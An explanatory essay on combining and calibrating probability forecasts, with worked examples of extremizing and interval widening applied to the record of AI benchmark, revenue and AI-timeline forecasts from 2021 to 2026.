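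Averaging forecasts does not add up what different people know. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and each of five forecasters has one clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Each forecaster should say 70% if their clue points to "yes" and 30% if it points to "no". The best combined forecast depends on whether the clues are independent.

| What the five forecasters know | Average forecast | Correct probability |
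|---|---|---|
| Five separate clues, all pointing to yes | 70% | 98.6% |
| Five separate clues, four pointing to yes and one to no | 62% | 93% |
| One clue that all five have seen, pointing to yes | 70% | 70% |

The first figure comes from turning each forecast into odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Odds from separate clues multiply, so five such forecasts give 2.33 to the fifth power, or about 69 to 1. Each forecaster was right to say 70%, because none of them knew what the others had seen.

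A simple rule for extremizing is to raise the odds of the combined forecast to some power:

new odds = (old odds)^a.

If *a* is above 1, the forecast moves away from 50%. The right value is 5 in the first row of the table and 1 in the last, which leaves the forecast unchanged. Real forecasters read much of the same news, so the right value for them lies between these extremes. An analyst can estimate it from past questions. One method that Moore and colleagues mention gives older forecasts less weight, then extremizes the result according to how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Another, in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), estimates what the crowd believes at each time, then recalibrates that estimate with a single fitted number.

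The same formula makes a forecast more cautious if a is below 1, which is equivalent to widening an interval. The project's 95% forecasts came true 90% of the time, so their odds of 19 to 1 should have been 9 to 1, which an a of about 0.75 produces. These individual forecasts therefore needed an a below 1, while the researchers' combined forecasts needed an a above 1. The formula can't correct a forecast of 100%, because its odds are infinite.

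If one forecaster in the example extremized her own forecast, she would say 98.6% whenever she should say 70%, and she would be wrong 30% of the time. Forecasters can each be overconfident while their average is too cautious. If all five turned their 70% clues into 85% forecasts, each would be too sure, but their average of 85% would still be well below the 98.6% that five separate clues justify together. If they had all seen the same clue, the average would be too high as well.

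A forecasting platform's track record is limited evidence about any one member's calibration. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users enter whole distributions for numeric questions, and the site combines them into a community forecast. If 90% of the true values fall inside the community's 90% intervals, that is a good reason to trust the community forecast, but it doesn't show that a typical member's own intervals are wide enough, because combining forecasts can correct errors that individual members still make. To find that out, a member has to check how often her own intervals contain the true value.

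### What happens when forecasters are told to widen

None of these studies told a random subset of forecasters to widen their ranges and gave the rest no such instruction. The Good Judgment Project came closest because it assigned its training at random. But the training combined a warning about overconfidence with advice on comparison classes, averaging and models, and Moore and colleagues can't say which part helped. Forecasters also gave probabilities for events, so the results don't show how the same warning would affect a 90% interval.

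An analyst can still test part of the advice on existing records from economists and finance chiefs, by widening the old intervals by a fixed multiplier and scoring them again. This gives a fair estimate of what the multiplier would have done. It can't show how much economists would widen their ranges if asked to, or whether those who were already cautious would respond as much as those whose ranges were too narrow.

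The records also mostly cover short-term forecasts. IARPA generally wanted questions that would have an answer within a year, the finance chiefs forecast one year ahead, and the economists' distributions extend about two years. The economists' data suggest that overconfidence grows with the forecast horizon, but two years is too short to show how fast it would keep growing, or whether the multiplier for a ten-year forecast would be 2, 5 or something larger.

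## How forecasts of AI and other technologies have turned out

Since 2021, several groups have put probability distributions on the scores AI systems would reach on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. In the first contests, some scores were so far above the forecasts that ranges centred too low were a bigger problem than their width. In a later survey about 2025, people's 80% ranges were close to calibrated.

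### The first contests

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up the first contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

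The largest miss was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The record was 6.9% in 2021, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The record reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecasts, above the 90% range. The other two results were less surprising, with systems improving somewhat faster than forecast at understanding videos and somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool them.

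Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it capped the width of some distributions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% range would have contained the MMLU result. He was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 with a tool that had no cap. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

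Stretching the range around the same centre would have been a poor remedy. A symmetrical range around 12.7% would have to start at −25% to include 50.3%. On a logarithmic scale it would start at 3.2%, which is still too low because a record score can't fall below its existing level of 6.9%. The range needed extra width only at the top, which supports stretching the two ends separately, as Clemen and Lichtendahl did for the space debris expert.

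Researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts resolved. Had the forecasts resolved a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A smooth, single-peaked distribution describes such a score badly, because the score can stay flat for a year and then jump. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested using the histories of older benchmarks as a base rate, such as LAMBADA, where scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought that even a MATH score of 80% should have been given more than a 5% chance, but admitted to saying so with hindsight.

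In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus community did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had a good range for MATH but were far too low on MMLU again. Over the two years, three of their four ranges for MATH and MMLU were too low.

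Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and guessed how much each would add. He expected only some of these improvements to happen, but most did. He also forgot that developers would train larger models on more data. Listing the sources and estimating their effects helped him centre his forecast in roughly the right place, which Hypermind's forecasters had failed to do on MMLU.

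### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists or superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong forecasting record. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

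| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes came faster than most forecasters expected. The experts did better than the superforecasters, even though their ranges were narrower. In 2023, Steinhardt compared the two groups' forecasts for 2024 and found that the experts' 95th percentile was closer to their median, but their ranges were higher. The 2024 results weren't known yet, so he used the Metaculus forecast, which had an extra year of information, as a stand-in. A well-calibrated 95th percentile has a 5% chance of being too low. Under the Metaculus forecast, the MMLU score had a 50% chance of passing the superforecasters'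 95th percentile and a 30% chance of passing the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%.

The width of an interval also mattered once its centre was reasonable. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Metaculus gave only a 7% chance that the result would exceed his. The extra 2.5 points halved the chance of a miss, which Steinhardt attributes to his practice with calibration. He thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

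In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. They had not accounted for the then very recent result of 50.3%, and by June 2023 the record was already 69.6%. Looking up the current score would have helped them more than widening their intervals by any ordinary multiplier.

### The survey about 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of the 421 participants read its newsletter or followed it on social media, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Participants could add an 80% range to their best guess. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

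| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
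| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Of the 906 ranges, 702 (77%) contained the result. By the normal formula, a multiplier of 1.06 would have raised this to 80%, and a multiplier of 1.5 to about 93%. Widening the ranges substantially would therefore have made this group underconfident.

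That conclusion rests on only seven results, since ranges for the same question tend to contain or miss the outcome together. The seven hit rates run from 58% to 87%, so a different set of questions could easily have given a noticeably better or worse average. Giving a range was also optional, and fewer than four in ten respondents to each question gave a usable one. Those who did may have been more practised.

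The median forecast was too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high for SWE-Bench Verified and public concern. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters underestimated Cybench because they ignored the trend in earlier scores, and others because they expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make their models look dangerous.

People also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI models in four areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

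OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Someone who had widened their range the day before the announcement would have covered part of the change, but someone who waited could move the range instead.

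A range also has to allow for changes in the test. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later revised its end-of-year score from 66.3% to 72.6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from 2025 and late 2026 are not directly comparable. Widening a range past a test's maximum score cannot make it more likely to contain the result, yet some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is roughly the maximum possible.

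### Moving the centre of the revenue forecast

The revenue question had the lowest hit rate, and its starting figure was out of date. The survey form gave the three companies' combined annualized revenue as $4.7 billion, which included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the form's total, and the same growth from the newer figure would have given $21.8 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, so the old starting figure explains roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale.

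Suppose a forecaster's 80% range was $11 billion to $23 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The interval score for an 80% range is its width plus a penalty of 10 points per unit missed, so this range scores 12 plus 74, or 86. Widening the range to reach the result without moving its centre gives $8.4 billion to $30.4 billion, which scores 22. If the forecaster instead updates the starting figure and keeps the same relative width, the range becomes about $15 billion to $31 billion, which contains the result and scores about 16.

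The forecaster could not have known that this would be enough. But checking the starting figure costs nothing in width.

### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

FRI also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of these tasks by the hours a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result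 of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the forecasts for the end of the year.

FRI's benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In February 2026, FRI published a panel's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

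Parity is not a clear win, so this question is still open, but 2033 now looks very late. Some of the superforecasters had objected that the benchmark uses human forecasts from 2024, and that it tests many AI systems, so one would eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, stressed those objections in an article and noted that superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on market questions. That lead disappeared within months.

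These cases make forecasters seem to underestimate the pace of progress more than they do on average. A question about when something will happen can resolve early only if it happens early. Forecasts that gave too early a date take longer to be proven wrong, and many are still open. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has the same problem. Questions with a fixed date, such as the scores for the end of 2025, avoid it.

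There is also some evidence of errors in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of public forecasts, found that notable predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, though people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

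### When several misses are one error

If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities about 1 in 500. Both groups' forecasts would then look badly wrong. But if the same surprise produced all four outcomes, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% (about 1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6% (about 1 in 12) for the experts. This is still a poor result, but it could reflect one unlucky forecast.

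The outcomes were probably closer to one surprise than to four, because better general-purpose language models raise scores on many tests at once. In June 2023 the records on both MATH and MMLU came from GPT-4, which researchers had trained further for MATH but not for MMLU. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite strongly correlated across models.

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the amount of evidence. If every pair of errors has correlation r, then n errors are worth about

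n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones when an analyst estimates the average error. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.9. Twenty misses on the same side would then say about as much as two.

One shared assumption can do the same to a whole model. Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report estimated when transformative AI would arrive from trends in computing power and its cost. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra and the researcher Tom Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, several times faster than they had assumed. A forecaster who used that model to give ranges for ten different outcomes would have carried the same error into all of them.

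This limits the usefulness of a multiplier estimated from past AI forecasts. An analyst who calculated one from the contests of 2021 and 2022 would mostly measure how badly forecasters underestimated one wave of language models. The ranges in the 2025 survey were already close to calibrated, and that multiplier would have made them much too wide. The analyst needs misses from different periods and with different causes, and there are few so far.

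Disagreement between experts can also be used to set the width. Murphy and colleagues find that, across their panel's questions, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. If variation here means variance, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. A typical expert's range is therefore too narrow to represent what the group believes. But pooling does not correct an error that all the experts share.

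### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Forecasters have also been too optimistic about technology. In FRI's 2022 tournament, participants predicted what hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost in 2024 and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Climate experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
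| Carbon dioxide captured from the air (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on AI, but there they were closer to the truth. So applying a rule such as "technology moves faster than people think" would have improved the AI forecasts but made these other forecasts worse.

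These are medians, so they show the size and direction of the errors but not how many people's ranges missed. A range symmetric on a logarithmic scale around the superforecasters' median for hydrogen would have to run from $2.70 to $7.50 to contain the result, which is wide but could still be useful. For carbon capture, it would have to run from 0.01 to about 10 million tonnes, which is too wide to plan with. The forecasters needed a better idea of how many plants would be running two years later.

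Forecasts can be usefully compared with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. FRI found that individual forecasters beat neither rule across the 38 resolved questions. The group median was much more accurate than individuals and probably beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules were hard to beat partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change would do badly on a question about a fast-moving benchmark.

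FRI also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100. The record so far is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### Two formats, two forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet, but surveys show how much they depend on the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It was the most recent large survey of its kind as of early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

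Grace and colleagues mainly asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They randomly gave people one of two question formats. In the fractile format, people saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until each was reached. In the fixed-value format, they saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability of arrival by each date. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

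| Question | Years from 2023 until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, asked for years | 17 |
| All tasks, asked for probabilities | 34 |
| All tasks, both formats combined | 24 |
| All occupations, both formats combined | 93 |

People asked for probabilities put a 50% chance 34 years away, twice the 17 years given in the other format. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 34 years would mean a 29% chance within 17 years, compared with the 50% given in the other format. People asked for probabilities also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

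It isn't clear which format is more accurate. In experiments with known answers, asking about fixed values usually produced better-calibrated ranges, but the dates on the form may also act as hints. In the early AI forecasting contests, all the large misses underestimated the pace of progress, which gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. That is weak evidence, because the question here is much broader than a benchmark score.

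The last row of the table gives the forecast for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is nearly the same event as machines doing every task, yet the forecast is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupations group had first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

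AI Impacts, the organization behind the survey, combined the two questions in a reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* It gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a 60% range of 55 years. Part of that width comes from the gap between answers to the two questions, which respondents who answered only one could not have included in their own ranges.

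## Widening the interval on a single distant AI question

Someone who gives an 80% range for the arrival of human-level AI will get one result, possibly decades from now, and it will reveal little about whether the range was too narrow. There is still good reason to suspect that it is, because people's 80% and 90% ranges usually are, and the economists' record suggests that the problem grows with distance. It is harder to know how much to widen the range. Using a multiplier assumes that somebody knows the forecaster's hit rate, that the old questions resemble the new one, that the errors have a similar shape, and that feedback will expose a bad choice. All of these assumptions are harder to justify for a distant AI question.

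### What a multiplier takes for granted

Almost nobody has a hit rate for forecasts ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that a study the organization commissioned on such forecasts was difficult to learn from, partly because old forecasts are often too vague to judge.

One of the few usable datasets comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, though the border error was statistically reliable only at five years. Advice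 to be less sure would have raised the low probabilities most of them gave, which would have improved the border forecasts but worsened the nuclear ones.

Errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast with distance for borders as for weapons, so even a record of this length doesn't give one correction that fits every question. The data are thin, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had picked slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance.

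Most forecasters who want a multiplier will therefore have to take one from short-range AI questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts he had made for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025. He counted three of five results inside his intervals, although some of those forecasts were for the end of 2026 and still had two months left. If they were 80% intervals, the normal formula gives a multiplier of 1.5. But with only five results, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from 7 to 0.7.

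The two forecasts Todd missed were both far too low. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the record was already 94% by September. A multiplier estimated from his hit rate would have widened his ranges in both directions, even though both errors were in the same direction.

It is also unclear how closely short-range benchmark forecasts relate to long-range forecasts. In the survey about 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level ability can expect fast progress on them and still give a late date. They could forecast benchmarks very well and still get the date badly wrong.

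Errors on distant questions may also be much larger relative to the stated ranges. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. It happened in September 2026, less than two years into the expected 29. An 80% range extending a factor of 2.5 either side of that median would have run from 12 to 72 years, and would have needed a multiplier of about 3 to include the actual date. This case is extreme, and only events that came early could have been observed so soon after the survey, but it shows that a multiplier of 1.5 is not always enough.

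Feedback on the final answer won't come in time to help either, but forecasters do get news that makes them revise. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive by the end of 2027, and their group, the AI Futures Project, has since updated its dates every few months. In April 2026 the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's dates hardly changed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of these forecasters, had previously put a 50% chance on its arriving before 2029.

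Revisions like these allow a weak test of calibration. If a forecaster's probability for some event starts at p and is well calibrated, the squares of all its later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). From 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who moves from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, and up to 80% again has already reached 0.27, with the question still open. One such path could be chance, but many of them suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news.

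### The range on a scale of years from now

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a median of 5 years until some advanced AI system arrives, with an 80% range of 2 to 12.5 years. Each end is a factor of 2.5 from the median. Widening the range by a multiplier of 1.5 on a logarithmic scale raises that factor to the power 1.5, giving 3.95, so the range becomes about 1.3 to 20 years. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on this scale, the probabilities change as follows.

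| Arrival | Range as given | Range multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 1% | 7% |
| Within 2 years | 10% | 20% |
| Within 5 years | 50% | 50% |
| After 12.5 years | 10% | 20% |
| After 20 years | 3% | 10% |

Being less certain about the date therefore means assigning more probability to early arrival as well as late arrival. People can miss this because "nobody really knows" tends to sound like a reason to relax. The forecaster's probability of arrival within a year has risen more than fivefold, and they should ask whether they believe it. They may know a good deal about the next year, such as which models are in training, but very little about the 2040s. In that case, it would make more sense to extend only the upper end of the interval.

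The most likely moment also moves, from 3 years away to 1.6, because a wider bell curve on a logarithmic scale has an earlier peak. The difference between the most likely date and the median has caused confusion about published timelines. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, raises the same difference as a criticism, since many readers assume a scenario's date is the median forecast.

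Stretching the range in calendar years gives a worse result. The midpoint of 2 and 12.5 years is 7.25, and each end is 5.25 years away. Multiplying that distance by 1.5 gives a range from 0.6 years ago, in the spring of 2026, to 15.1 years from now. Stretching each side separately from the median by the same multiplier gives 0.5 to 16.25 years, but any multiplier above 1.67 puts the lower end in the past again.

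Published timelines are also much closer to symmetrical on a logarithmic scale than in calendar years. The philosopher Toby Ord describes two of them in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 for AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks had a median about 4 years away and an 80% range from 1 year to more than 25. Ord's own, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, had a median of 12 years and an 80% range of 3 to 100. In both cases the lower end is a quarter of the median, and the upper end is 6 to 8 times the median. In calendar years, Ord's upper end is almost ten times as far from the median as his lower end.

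The logarithmic scale has its own drawback because it depends on today's date. If the AI system has not arrived by December 2028, the lower end of the original range will be zero years away, and zero has no logarithm. The forecaster will then have to make a new estimate from that date.

The score also depends on the choice of scale. The interval score adds 10 points for each year by which the range misses, so the original range gets a 20-point penalty if AI arrives tomorrow and a 175-point penalty if it arrives in 30 years. Someone preparing for AI would probably mind the early surprise more. On a logarithmic scale, arrivals after 1 year and after 25 years get the same penalty, because each is a factor of 2 outside the range.

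### Other ways to widen the same range

Multiplying is only one way to allow for more uncertainty. The table applies several others to the same forecast, with all figures in years.

| What the forecaster does | 80% range | Median | Chance within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original range | 2.0 to 12.5 | 5.0 | 10% |
| Multiplies it by 1.5 | 1.3 to 20 | 5.0 | 20% |
| Multiplies it by 1.06, from the survey about 2025 | 1.9 to 13 | 5.0 | 11% |
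| Mixes three scenarios | 2.0 to 21 | 5.2 | 10% |
| Sets aside 5% for "never" | 2.0 to 16 | 5.2 | 9.5% |
| Sets aside 10% for "never" | 2.1 to no upper end | 5.5 | 9% |
| Gives one-fifth of the weight to a base rate | 2.1 to 71 | 6.1 | 8.5% |

The scenario mixture gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario with a median of 3 years, 40% to a steady one with a median of 6, and 20% to a long stall with a median of 20. Each scenario's 80% range runs from half its median to twice its median. The mixture's upper end is about the same as the multiplier's, but its chance of arrival within 2 years stays at 10%, because only the stall scenario added width. A forecaster who thinks an even faster scenario is possible can add it and say why.

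Todd's experience supports this approach. In early 2025, he wasn't sure whether AI would continue on a recent faster trend or return to the older, slower one, so his forecasts were often halfway between. Progress then followed the faster trend. A range that peaks halfway between two trends gives the most probability to an outcome that neither trend leads to, and widening the range by a multiplier leaves the peak there. Todd also says he hadn't appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

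Some evidence supports mixing different people's long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues found that the average of several people's probabilities beat the typical individual's, and that the gain was largest at 25 years. Evidence for mixing one person's own scenarios is weaker. The Good Judgment Project's training in imagining best and worst cases improved accuracy but had no effect on calibration.

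One person's scenarios may also share the same mistake. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, combined three methods of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, using AI companies' revenue, the length of tasks AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all of them, and the group said they might have subconsciously picked numbers that fitted their existing views. Agreement between methods is much better evidence when different people have set them up.

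Setting aside some probability for "never" is a matter of logic more than evidence. A forecaster who spreads 100% over dates has ruled out the possibility that the event never happens, whether they meant to or not. The Forecasting Research Institute handled this well in its spring 2026 survey by asking experts how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and then, if so, in which year. The median answers were 80% and 2050. If it happened, there was a 25% chance it would be before 2039 and a 25% chance it would be after 2065. Including the other 20% moves the date by which the probability reaches 50% from 2050 to roughly 2057.

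Nobody can have a track record on "never", and small changes in its probability matter a lot. In the example, raising it from 5% to 10% moves the interval's upper end from 16 years to infinity. A forecaster can avoid this by first giving the chance of "not by 2100", then a range for the date if the event happens. Otherwise, the top of a wide range may mostly reflect the guess about "never". A commenter on *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195 and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

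A reference class gives a starting point that doesn't depend on the forecaster's view of current progress. One crude version counts the years in which people have tried and failed. If nobody has succeeded in n years and the forecaster knows nothing else, a standard rule puts the chance of success in the next m years at

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

AI research began in 1956, about 70 years ago, so the rule gives a 3% chance within 2 years and a median of 71 years. The last row of the table puts a fifth of the weight on this estimate and the rest on the original forecast. This weighting hardly changes the lower end of the interval but moves the upper end out to 71 years.

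Choosing where to start counting is difficult. If the forecaster starts in 2012, when deep learning took off, the chance within 2 years is 12% and the median is 15 years. Tetlock and colleagues faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. They left out countries like Iceland and Fiji because including all 200 or so countries would have made proliferation look much rarer than it was among those that might plausibly have built a bomb.

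In their data, the forecasters did modestly better than the base rates, even though the researchers had calculated those rates with hindsight. This suggests that people can improve on a base rate at long range, at least when the question is about a familiar kind of event. There are no past arrivals of human-level AI to count, so the rule above deserves less weight than a base rate for proliferation would.

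A multiplier borrowed from short-range AI forecasts depends heavily on which record it comes from. The survey about 2025 implies 1.06, which barely changes the example, while Todd's three hits out of five imply 1.5. A short-range record can also be used to shift the range. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the group later raised to about 75%. Dividing the example's figures by 0.75 would give a median of 6.7 years and a range of 2.7 to 16.7 years.

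That correction would have looked doubtful within months. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the part of the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Broad and narrow timelines

Ord makes the fullest case for wide ranges. He argues that well-informed people disagree about AI timelines by decades, so giving a narrow range amounts to assuming that those who disagree with you are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do. He adds that even people famous for short timelines have wide distributions. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept his median of 2038 but said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

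Another reason to widen the interval is that a model's output leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the original Bio Anchors model put the median date of AGI at 2053 and a 2023 update put it at 2043, and even 2043 now looks late. Forecasters often adjust for this by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead thought his group's model was too confident in giving the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he cut these to 60% and 80%. On a logarithmic scale, this widens the spread by a factor of about 1.3 and moves the median from 1.8 to 2.3 years away.

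Lifland also pushed his dates later for "unknown unknowns". He had done the same with an earlier model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, and in August he still thought his own median of 2030 had been the better estimate. Three months later, METR's estimate surprised the group in the other direction. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive from the group's model, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Unknown unknowns can also make things happen sooner, so an adjustment that only ever moves dates later shifts the forecast rather than allowing for uncertainty.

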